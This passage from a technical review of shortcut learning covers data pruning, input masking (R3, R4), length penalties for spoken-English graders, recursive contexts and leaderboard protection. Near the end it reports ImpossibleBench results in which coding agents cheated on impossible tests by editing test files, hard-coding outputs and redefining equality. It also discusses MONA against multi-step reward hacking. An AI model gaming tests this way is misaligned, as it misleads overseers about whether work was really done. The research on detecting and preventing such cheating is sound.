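The same rule would do harm when the shortcut is strong. On Waterbirds, the background makes nearly all the typical pictures easy, so the hardest pictures are mostly the exceptions. For their benchmark results, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and dropped hard examples only from the groups that carry the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% with ordinary training to 90.9% on Waterbirds, and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. These results show that difficulty matters within a group, but because they relied on group labels, they don't show that the method works without them.

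The two recommendations are compatible, since an example can be hard because its core feature is unclear or because its shortcut points to the wrong answer. Examples of the first kind are worth dropping if they contain the shortcut, while those of the second kind are worth keeping. A single score can't distinguish the two kinds, and a developer without shortcut labels may not know whether the shortcut is weak or strong.

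### Two scores instead of one

Fazla and Hashemi measure the two kinds of difficulty separately, using two networks. They bias the first on purpose by reweighting every example after each pass through the data. The new weight is exp(−loss / median loss), so an example with almost no loss has a weight near 1 and one with three times the median loss has a weight of 0.05. Examples that the network learned quickly, which tend to be the ones where the shortcut works, come to dominate its training.

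The second network trains with the first one frozen. Its loss is computed on its own output plus the logarithm of the first network's probabilities. If the first network gives 95% to the wrong class, the second must favour the right class by 2.9 units to bring the combined prediction to even odds. Where the first network is already right, the second can do little to lower the loss. This pushes the second network towards features that the first one missed. An example's shortcut score is its average loss in the first network over training, and its core score is its average loss in the second.

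The selection algorithm first separates examples with high shortcut scores, the likely exceptions, and keeps as many as the budget allows. It fills the remaining places from the other examples, choosing those with the clearest core features. For small budgets it samples across all levels of core difficulty instead, to preserve variety. Worst-group accuracy with 10% of the data was:

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Group-balanced 10% (uses labels) | Two-score 10% |
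|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

The method matched or beat balancing with labels on three of the four datasets and came within a point of it on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8% on Waterbirds and by about two points on MetaShift, but it rose on the other two.

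A budget of 10% happens to suit Waterbirds well. The training set has 240 exceptions, and 10% of it is about 480 pictures, so if the algorithm finds all the exceptions, they make up half the pictures kept and the background predicts almost nothing. The method saves no computation the first time, because both scoring networks train on the full dataset. It also assumes that whatever a network learns fastest is the shortcut. All four benchmarks have strong shortcuts that fit this assumption, so they don't test what happens when the core feature is easier to learn.

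Exceptions can also be used without discarding any examples. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for examples whose internal representation lies closer to the centre of another class than to that of their own. They treat these as the exceptions, estimate where each class would be centred if exceptions and typical examples counted equally, and learn a transformation that moves the representations there. On average, worst-group accuracy was about 20 points higher than with ordinary training.

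Their proof requires the shortcut to be strong. If the shortcut matches the label in a share ρ of cases and its signal is *B* times as large as the core feature's, the method separates the exceptions only when (2ρ − 1)*B*² > 1. *B* must therefore exceed about 1.05 at a 95% match and about 2.2 at a 60% match. A weak shortcut like the glasses could easily fail this condition.

### How much data to keep

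Random discarding changes only the number of examples, but that can matter too. In the description-length account introduced earlier, a rule takes *L* bits to describe, plus *D* excess bits for each of *N* training examples. Recording a label takes −log₂ *p* bits if the rule gave it probability *p*, and part of that length reflects randomness that no rule could predict. *D* excludes this part because it is the same for every rule and doesn't affect the comparison.

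Marty and colleagues add a third rule to the shortcut and the core rule. It is the longest and most accurate of the three, because it also uses complex cues to work out which environment an example came from, such as which hospital took an X-ray. It may fail in a new environment. The earlier formula gives the lower threshold, *N*min, above which the core rule is cheaper than the shortcut. The core rule is also cheaper than the environment rule as long as *L*core + *N*·*D*core < *L*env + *N*·*D*env, which gives an upper threshold:

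*N*max = (*L*env − *L*core) / (*D*core − *D*env)

Suppose the three rules are right 75%, 85% and 100% of the time in training, and take 100, 500 and 5,000 bits to describe. With well-calibrated probabilities, their excess costs are 0.81, 0.61 and 0 bits per example. The total costs in bits are:

| Rule | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | **911** | 4,156 | 8,213 |
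| Core | 1,110 | **3,549** | 6,598 |
| Environment | 5,000 | 5,000 | **5,000** |

The core rule takes the fewest bits in total between about 1,990 and 7,380 examples. Randomly cutting 10,000 examples to 5,000 would move the learner from the environment rule to the core rule, and cutting further to 1,000 would move it to the shortcut. There may also be no such range. If the environment rule itself took only 1,500 bits, the learner would switch to it directly from the shortcut at about 1,730 examples, and random discarding would never lead it to the core rule.

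Marty and colleagues tested the two thresholds on separate versions of a coloured-digit dataset, in which a network must classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. In the first version, shape always predicted the label and colour predicted it 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. In the second, shape was right 85% of the time, and the link between colour and label was reversed between two equally common environments, so colour alone was useless. A watermark, drawn from 50 patterns per environment, showed which link applied. This is the reverse case described earlier, in which networks move from shape to the watermark as the dataset grows. With more watermark patterns, the switch happened at a larger dataset size.

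These were small networks on a simple task, and they shifted gradually between features, although the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory still suggests that random discarding can help when the unreliable clue predicts better than the core feature but is harder to learn, provided that enough data remain to learn the core feature. Random discarding backfires when the unreliable clue is easier to learn, as in Waterbirds and most of the other benchmarks. A developer can't work out how much data to keep by checking accuracy on held-out data from the same source, because the environment rule scores highest there.

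Discarding too many examples can also create new shortcuts by chance. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant feature that is equally likely to be present or absent. The chance that it takes the same value in all *n* examples of a rare class is 2^(1−*n*), which is 1 in 16 for five examples and 1 in 512 for ten. An image has thousands of such features, so some will probably take the same value in all ten examples. Examples from the common class can show that these features don't distinguish the classes, but random discarding removes many of those examples too.

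### Deleting examples after training

A network can learn a shortcut from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a handful of training pictures from one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 pictures. They then counted the test pictures for which adding the pattern noticeably raised the network's estimated probability of that class. With a strong noise pattern, one to three training examples were enough to raise this count significantly. In a test with natural contexts such as autumn scenery, ten examples had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

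Deleting the examples after the network had trained on them did little to weaken the shortcut. Yang and colleagues continued training for 70 passes without them, and separately tried to estimate and subtract their influence on the weights. One likely reason both methods failed is that the remaining data don't correct the shortcut. If the pattern was a bright square in a corner that is black in every other picture, the other pictures don't update the weights attached to those pixels. Weight decay does affect those weights, because it steadily shrinks all weights. Both weight decay and adding noise to the inputs reduced the problem without eliminating it.

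Later work has shown that which examples contain the shortcut matters more than how many do. Mulchandani and Kim added the word "never" to 100 examples labelled as contradictions in a MultiNLI training set of 191,504. Worst-group accuracy on test examples with the same word was 67.4% when no training example contained a negation word, 55.2% when the 100 were the easiest contradictions, and 1.0% when they were the hardest. Their pruning also worked where the 2022 deletion methods failed, because it removed the harmful examples before training began. A developer who finds such examples later would do better to retrain from scratch than to continue from the existing weights.

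## What happens when the shortcut is masked from the input?

Unlike subsampling, masking keeps every training example and removes the shortcut from each one. It requires knowing where the shortcut is in each input, but not which examples are the exceptions.

### Deleting, blanking, randomizing and penalizing

A developer can delete a feature from a table of data by dropping its column, so the model never receives it. Deleting part of a picture is harder with a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, which needs a complete grid of pixels. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that such a network needs a filler in place of the missing pixels, such as black, noise or a blur. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and treats each one as a separate token, so the developer can leave out the patches that show the background.

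Replacing part of an input with a filler is called blanking, and the filler can become a clue. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which blanking any small part of a picture made convolutional networks misclassify it, apparently because they relied on the pattern of blanks. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that a grey filler disturbed a ResNet-50 less than a black one, and that carrying the mask through the network's layers disturbed it less than either. A network trained on blanked pictures throughout can probably adapt to the filler, but the outline of the blank may still reveal the shortcut, as when a hole in the exact shape of a cow shows that the picture contained a cow.

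Randomizing replaces the feature with a value chosen without regard to the label. If each bird gets a random land or water background, the background matches the label half the time, as it does after subsampling, but no pictures are discarded. The developer can then use the trained model on ordinary pictures, whereas after training with deleted or blanked backgrounds, they usually have to mask those pictures too.

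Penalizing leaves the input alone and adds a term to the training loss that grows when the model's output responds to the feature.

The effect of masking also depends on where in the network it happens. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran trained image classifiers on a picture and on a copy without a particular cue. At a chosen layer, they replaced the first run's internal values at the cue's location with those from the second run. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but little of it in late layers, because by then the network had spread the cue's influence to other locations. Masking the input avoids this problem because the cue never enters the network.

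### Training a model to ignore part of its input

The penalty approach goes back to a 2017 method by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez called "right for the right reasons", or R3. Someone marks the irrelevant part of each input with a mask *m*, which is 1 where a feature is irrelevant and 0 where it is relevant. Apart from a general penalty on large weights, the training loss is then

ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ · ‖*m* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x*)‖².

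The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) measures how much the output would change if each input feature changed slightly, ⊙ keeps only the marked features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

R3 can miss a shortcut because a gradient describes the model only at one point. Suppose a network's output has one constant value when the brightness of a corner of the picture is below 0.5 and another when it is above. At brightness 0.2 and 0.8 the gradient is zero, so R3 adds no penalty, even though the output depends entirely on the corner.

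Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalize the largest gradient anywhere near the training example. For each example, their method, R4, works as follows:

1. Compute the prediction and the ordinary loss.
2. Vary the marked features by up to a set amount ε, leaving the others fixed.
3. Look for the variation that changes the gradient on the marked features most.
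4. Add λ times that worst case to the loss, and update the model.

In the corner example, the search finds the jump at 0.5 if ε is at least 0.3. An exact search is impractical for a real network, but there are three approximations. The first tries random variations and takes the worst. The second adjusts a variation step by step to make it worse. Both can miss the true worst case. The third passes intervals instead of single numbers through the network to get an upper limit on the change, which may be too high but is never too low.

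The researchers tested R4 on digits with a grey patch in one corner, photographs of skin lesions, images of plants and film reviews. In training, the shade of the patch gave away the digit, and every positive review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". At test time, the patches and names were random. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | Digits | Skin lesions | Plants | Reviews |
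|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 0.1 |
| R3 | 85.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| Best earlier method on images | 88.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 | not run |
| R4, random search | 88.9 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| R4, step-by-step search | 89.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| R4, intervals | 94.7 | 71.5 | 82.3 | not run |

On every dataset, at least one version of R4 had the best result, but it was not always the same version. Some results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for random search on the plant dataset. The networks were small, and the interval version did not run on the two largest, ResNet-18 and BERT.

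R4 still worked with masks for only 20% of the training examples. Errors in the masks did more harm than missing masks. Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they also penalized the model for using core features. Masks that were slightly too small made little difference.

More recent work applies a similar penalty to robots. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to mark the robot and the objects that matter for a given instruction. While fine-tuning a large pretrained robot model, they penalized it when its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the camera image) differed from these marks. The robot model doesn't need the marks after training. In a simulated coffee-making task with unfamiliar objects scattered on the table, the success rate of the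 model π0.5 rose from 58% to 85%. Without the extra objects, it rose from 90% to 92%.

### When a copy of the shortcut remains

Suppose the developer blanks the shortcut in the two-clue example, but the input still contains a proxy that copies the shortcut correctly 95% of the time, whatever the label. The proxy agrees with the label if the shortcut is right and the copy is correct, or if the shortcut is wrong and the copy is wrong too:

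0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

In the masked training data, the core clue is right 90% of the time and the proxy 90.5%, so the best predictor follows the proxy. After conditions change, the shortcut agrees with the label 5% of the time and the proxy 9.5%, so masking the shortcut raises accuracy only from 5% to 9.5%. A predictor that followed the core clue would be half a point less accurate in training but would score 90% under the new conditions.

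A proxy that matches the shortcut with probability *q* agrees with the label with probability 0.05 + 0.9*q*, so on its own it outranks the core clue only if *q* is above 94.4%. Weaker proxies can still outrank it together. Two proxies that each match the shortcut 85% of the time, with independent errors, are individually right about the label only 81.5% of the time. When they agree, in about three out of four examples, they are right 92.3% of the time, so the best predictor follows them over the core clue. To judge whether masking will work, a developer therefore needs to check how well all the remaining irrelevant features together predict the masked shortcut.

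### Masking one of several shortcuts

The remaining features can also include other shortcuts unrelated to the masked one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, first documented that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. They built UrbanCars, in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a stop sign or a cow. Both clues are right in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly one is wrong in 9.5%, and both are wrong in 0.25%.

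The same paper reported a natural example in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Another ResNet-50 was trained on pictures with altered textures, which discourages it from using texture as a shortcut. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points. Its overall accuracy started lower, at 60.1%, and fell by less, 17.3 points.

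Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a theorem for when this happens. In the model behind it, every clue either agrees or disagrees with the label, and the clues are independent of each other given the label. With unlimited data, logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) gives a clue that is right with probability *p* a weight equal to the log-odds of its reliability:

λ(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

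A randomized shortcut is right half the time, so its weight is ln 1 = 0 and it drops out. A group here consists of the examples in which the core clue is right and a particular set of shortcuts is "flipped", meaning that those shortcuts point to the wrong answer. The model classifies a group correctly exactly when

core weight + weights of unmasked aligned shortcuts − weights of unmasked flipped shortcuts > 0.

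Take a core clue that is right 90% of the time, a strong shortcut that is right 95% of the time and a weak one that is right 85% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. The totals for the four groups are:

| Flipped shortcuts | Nothing masked | Only weak masked | Only strong masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 |
| Weak only | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| Strong only | 0.99 | **−0.75** | 3.93 |
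| Both | **−2.48** | **−0.75** | 0.46 |

With nothing masked, the model fails only when both shortcuts are flipped. When only the strong shortcut is flipped, the core clue and the weak shortcut together outweigh it, 3.93 to 2.94. Masking the weak shortcut removes its support, so the model then fails whenever the strong shortcut is flipped. If only the strong shortcut is masked, the model gets every group right, because the core clue alone outweighs the weak shortcut.

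In general, masking a shortcut stops the model from classifying a group correctly if the shortcut was aligned there and the group's total was positive but no larger than the shortcut's weight. Worst-group accuracy never falls, however, because the worst group is always one in which every unmasked shortcut is flipped, and masking another shortcut raises that group's total. A developer can stop once the core clue outweighs all the unmasked shortcuts combined, and masking the strongest shortcuts first reaches that point with the fewest masks. The same rule applies to the proxy from the previous example, whose weight of 2.25 at 90.5% reliability just exceeds the core clue's 2.20.

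Alavi shows that the same addition rule holds for the maximum-margin classifier when every clue is perfectly reliable in training. But each weight then depends on how large the clue's signal is in the input (its availability), so availability determines which clue the classifier relies on most.

The theorem assumes that the developer randomizes the masked shortcuts in every training example. In simulations that edited only half of the examples, the masked shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted drops in group accuracy occurred. The theorem also assumes that the developer can mask one shortcut without affecting another. This can be hard, because *MiMu* (2025) notes that a single token may carry information about several shortcuts.

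### The addition rule in deep networks

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 99.2% accuracy under training conditions and 0% on its worst group. Randomizing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% the network could reach from the animals alone.

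The experiment covered all 16 combinations of masked shortcuts. When one more shortcut was masked, 97.6% of the significant changes in group accuracy were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the newly masked shortcut had been aligned and another shortcut, still unmasked, was flipped.

Further masking lowered the score by 8.5 points for groups whose flipped shortcuts were all already masked, contrary to the prediction that it would have no effect on them. This is probably because the network often misidentified the animal itself, and the aligned shortcuts had been correcting those mistakes.

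Learning to ignore some shortcuts did not teach the network to ignore others. Masking only four of eight shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on groups where only the unmasked shortcuts were flipped.

The effect was smaller in a pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark added as a second shortcut. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was flipped. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was flipped. Worst-group accuracy still rose, from 66.5% with no masking to 85.8% with the watermark randomized, 93.4% with the background randomized and 98.2% with both.

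These experiments used exact edits, which are possible because the researchers assembled the pictures from separate layers. A developer with ordinary photographs has to generate the edits. Alavi's automated method compares pictures that the model gets wrong or is unsure about with pictures that it classifies confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into proposed edits, such as removing a water background. The method keeps the edits that change the classifier's output more than comparable irrelevant edits do. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

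| Dataset | ERM | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5 | 78.9 | 98.0 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 |

Training with generated edits did better than ordinary training on all three datasets, but 13.5 to 22.1 points worse than training with exact edits. The generated edits rarely damaged the bird or car, but they often failed to remove the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. The check can also accept edits that alter the core feature, which affects what the method can guarantee.

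On CelebA, generated edits did no better than ordinary training (42.8% against 44.8%). Signs of gender are spread across the face, and in one run the method discarded the direct gender edit and kept one for beards, which leaves many of those signs in the picture.

### Editing the text when the model is used

Language models can often edit text more easily than image models can edit photographs. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses this to mask a shortcut without retraining the classifier. For each text, another model writes one version for every value of the shortcut. A biography, for example, gets one version with a man's name and pronouns and one with a woman's. The method then averages the classifier's predictions across the versions.

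This works for the same reason as the addition rule. If the shortcut and the relevant content are independent given the label, the shortcut only adds a constant to the log-odds. Suppose the content of a biography gives odds of 1.5 to 1 (60%) that its subject is an attorney. Gender, as a shortcut with 95% reliability, multiplies or divides those odds by 19. The classifier then gives 97% with one gender and 7% with the other, which average to 52%. That is closer to 50% than it should be, given the 60% from the content alone, but it doesn't depend on the person's gender. Content that points more strongly to "attorney" always raises the average, so the method ranks biographies in the same order as the best predictor that ignores gender.

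In one task, models had to tell attorneys from paralegals, with gender as the shortcut. In another, they judged solutions to maths problems, each followed by a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data in which the shortcut had 95% strength, then reversed the correlation for the test. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5:

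| Method | Maths grading | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Shortcut removed from the text | 0.659 | 0.919 |
| Average over edited versions | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Separate models trained on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Removing the shortcut gave similar rankings to averaging over its values, as the theory predicts, and both methods came close to the results of training on balanced data. These models had learned to predict both the whole text and the label. When models learned to predict only the label, averaging matched balanced training on occupation but scored lower on maths (0.676 against 0.791).

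The method requires the developer to know the shortcut and all its possible values, and to edit the input accurately. The opinion sentences had fixed wording, so they were easy to replace. Most shortcuts in ordinary text are harder to isolate.

### When the shortcut is not a separate part of the input

Some shortcuts are properties of the whole input. In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) studied models that grade learners' spoken English, where the shortcut is the length of the answer. They cite a 2002 study by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, who tested ways to trick an automated essay scorer. The most successful was to repeat the same paragraphs 37 times. The software gave that essay the top score, while a human reader gave it the lowest.

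A model that reads a transcript doesn't receive the word count as a separate input, so there is nothing to blank and no gradient for R3 or R4 to penalize, but it can still infer the length from the sequence of words. Length is also partly legitimate evidence, since better speakers tend to say more. Gao and colleagues therefore compared how closely human and model scores followed length, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the answers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation with word count was 0.66 for the human scores and 0.87 for those of a fine-tuned text model. The correlation with speaking time was 0.45 for the human scores and 0.71 for those of a model that used the audio.

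Their solution penalizes the output. Training minimizes

−ρ(model score, human score) + λ · ρ(model score, word count),

where ρ is a smooth approximation of rank correlation. At λ of about 0.13, the text model's correlation with word count fell to the human level, and its agreement with human scores remained competitive. The audio model, with speaking time in place of word count, reached the human level at about 0.17, with a moderate loss of agreement. Stronger penalties reduced the reliance on length further, but agreement with human scores then fell more sharply.

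Because the penalty applies to the score, it also affects proxies for length. The number of different words in an answer is closely correlated with the total number of words (0.95), and the text model's reliance on it also fell, although the penalty didn't include it. Reliance on a measure of how clearly the speech recognizer could make out the words, which is much less closely tied to length, mostly didn't change until the penalty became strong. Gao and colleagues tested learners' ordinary answers, not deliberately padded ones, so it is unclear how well the penalty would stop someone from gaming the score.

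## What does cutting short context, feedback or planning prevent?

Unlike masking, truncation can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified, because it removes everything past a chosen cutoff. The developer only has to know where the useful information ends.

### Hiding the rest of the reasoning

Language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each step can draw on everything written so far. A recursive model instead solves each subproblem in a separate context and passes back only the answer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding the rest of the text changes what a model learns.

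Researchers trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model trained on each worked solution as a single long text, called the full trace. A second, recursive model had the same architecture and trained on the same solutions, split into a separate context for each subproblem.

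The researchers planted a shortcut by using expressions of the form add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a sub-expression with the value *z*. In training, they chose Y so that the final answer always equalled *z*. If *z* is 3, squaring twice gives 81, which becomes 1, so Y is 2 and the answer is 3. A model that reads the full trace can skip the addition and copy the earlier 3. The recursive model does the addition in a context that contains the 1 and the 2 but not the value of Z. For the test, the researchers chose Y at random. If Y is 7 in the same example, the right answer is 8, but copying still gives 3.

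Five other constructions used different shortcuts, such as whether the answer came at an even or odd position in the trace. On expressions that followed the training pattern, the full-trace model was at least 99.7% accurate and the recursive model at least 90.3%. Results after the pattern broke, in percent, were:

| Shortcut in the full trace | Recursive model: accuracy | Full-trace model: accuracy | Full-trace model: answers matching the shortcut |
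|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Z | 87.3 | 7.0 | 92.7 |
| Number used in a discarded calculation | 86.0 | 0.3 | 99.3 |
| Sum of the first three results inside Z | 95.7 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| Sum of the last three results inside Z | 99.7 | 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Sum of the positions of zeros inside Z | 97.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 |
| Even or odd position of the answer | 99.7 | 9.7 | 90.3 |

The test is fair only if the recursive model can learn the right rule from its own contexts and can't reconstruct the shortcut from them. The researchers excluded constructions that broke either condition. In some, the final context didn't specify which of several sub-answers to return, so the recursive model could fail even without a shortcut. In others, the number passed back was a one-to-one code for *z*, so the recursive model could learn the shortcut from this proxy. Squaring twice prevents the number from serving as a proxy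 because 1, 3, 7 and 9 all give 1. The table therefore shows what isolation achieves when the contexts contain no proxy, which a developer can't assume in other settings.

Isolation also helped with longer problems. Both models were trained on traces of up to 595 tokens (the units of text a model processes). On traces 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the full-trace model was 24.5% accurate and the recursive model was 99.3% accurate. On traces more than five times that length, their accuracy was 9.7% and 76.4%, respectively. But when test problems came from the same distribution as the training data, the full-trace model matched the recursive model once it had enough training examples.

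Yang and colleagues explain this with a description-length argument like the one introduced earlier. A transformer that reads the full trace can also learn the recursive rule, and needs to be only a constant factor larger to do so, but a shortcut may have a shorter description. The researchers prove that if a full-trace rule fits the training data and is shorter than every rule that uses only the current context, it must fail on at least one training subproblem when that subproblem appears alone. A recursive model that fits its training data solves those subproblems whatever surrounds them, but it isn't guaranteed to solve new ones.

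### When the cut removes something the model needs

In these experiments, each context contained everything needed to solve the subproblem. In ordinary language-model training, developers often cut text less carefully. They commonly join documents end to end and divide the result into equal-length pieces, so a piece may start in the middle of a document.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, analysed a simple case in which such cuts do lasting harm. The first token in a sequence is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later token copies the first with probability *p* and otherwise takes the opposite value. Model A trains on whole sequences, while model B trains on the first token and the rest as separate pieces. B can learn that the later tokens tend to agree with each other, but not that each depends on the first.

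Suppose *p* is 0.9, both models have unlimited training data, and they now read a whole sequence that starts with 0. For the next token, A correctly gives 0 a probability of 90%. B treats the first token as another noisy copy and gives 0 a probability of only 82%. B's expected loss is 0.505 bits, about 8% more than A's 0.469. If the next two tokens are both 1, B then predicts a 1, while A still predicts a 0. The gap between the models shrinks as the sequence gets longer, but more training data doesn't close it.

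Ding and colleagues also trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, fitting whole documents into each piece wherever possible. With pieces of 2,048 tokens, the average reading-comprehension score rose from 46.7% to 48.9%. In one set of programming tasks, the share of generated programs that used undefined names fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, probably because fewer training programs had lost their definitions. These models are old, but the analysis of the two-valued sequence doesn't depend on model size.

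### Reporting fewer scores

In a machine learning competition, participants predict the hidden labels of a test set, and a public leaderboard shows how well each submission matches them. After enough submissions, participants can fit those labels without getting better at predicting new ones.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that requires no understanding of the task. A participant submits many sets of random labels, keeps those that are at least half right, and takes a majority vote for each label. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote matches about 61% of the hidden labels on average, but it would get only 50% right on new data.

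Their Ladder mechanism limits how much the scores reveal. The organizer chooses a step size η and treats each submission as follows, with lower losses being better:

1. Compute the submission's loss on the hidden labels.
2. If the loss is more than η below the participant's best reported loss, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

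If η is 0.01 and the best reported loss is 0.20, a submission with a loss of 0.193 gets back 0.20, and one with a loss of 0.184 gets back 0.18.

Losses run from 0 to 1, so the reported score can improve only about 1/η times. To describe all the feedback from *k* submissions, it is enough to list when the improvements happened and the new scores, which takes at most

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4*k*/η) bits.

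With η at 0.01, this is about 1,900 bits for 1,000 submissions and 2,900 bits for a million. Exact scores on 4,000 labels could take up to about 12,000 bits for 1,000 submissions and 12 million bits for a million.

A participant can adapt only to the feedback received, so fewer possible feedback histories mean fewer classifiers that the participant could end up submitting. The chance that the test set badly misjudges any one of them falls exponentially with its size. A large enough test set is therefore likely to be accurate for all of them at once. With *n* hidden labels and a suitable η, the reported best loss is, with high probability, within a constant times

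(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

of the true loss of the best submission so far. Halving this bound takes roughly eight times as many labels, but the number of submissions matters only through its logarithm. A leaderboard that reports precise scores can have an error that grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). No mechanism can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*), so the Ladder may not be the best possible.

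The Ladder keeps a separate best score for each account, so someone with many accounts gets more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the organizer can compensate by enlarging the test set roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

The drawback is that participants can't tell whether a small change helped. To limit this, Blum and Hardt developed a version of the Ladder that sets the threshold from the data, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition, the rankings barely changed. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the replay is evidence that this version does little harm, but not that it prevents overfitting. In a simulated attack with 4,000 labels, precise scores soon became badly inflated, while scores from this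 version had only a small bias.

### Withholding tests from coding agents

Unit tests are short programs that check code by running it on known inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A coding agent can pass them by solving the task or by tailoring its code to the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents tests they can't pass honestly and measures how often they cheat.

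Researchers changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, they might change the test to require 5, or keep the original test and add a second one that requires 5. They told agents to follow the written task, not to modify the tests, and to stop if the tests were wrong, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On 349 tasks based on real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests conflicted. Agents edited the test files, hard-coded the expected outputs, or redefined equality so that a value counted as equal to anything. Some made a function count its calls so that it could return different answers to the same input.

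Hiding the test files reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. The drop in cheating is partly automatic, since an agent that doesn't know a test requires the output 5 has little chance of returning it. The agents had less opportunity to cheat, but the result doesn't show that they became less willing to. They may have solved fewer of the original tasks because tests also clarify details that the written task leaves vague.

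Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored ordinary performance. This worked especially well for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only access doesn't prevent hard-coding or redefining equality, because an agent can do both without changing the tests.

Restricting feedback involved a similar trade-off. Averaged over the models, allowing repeated submissions raised success on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on the conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. Another approach let agents report a faulty task and stop, without withholding anything from them. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tests from 54% to 9%, with a fairly small loss of ordinary performance, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These are all 2025 models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current agents cheat.

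### Keeping later rewards from earlier steps

An agent that acts in several steps can use an early one to make a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting off that credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For an action at step *i*, the two methods maximize:

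- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** the expected value of *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …
- **MONA:** *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ, which is at most 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. *A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what happens. An agent can still learn a long plan this way, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

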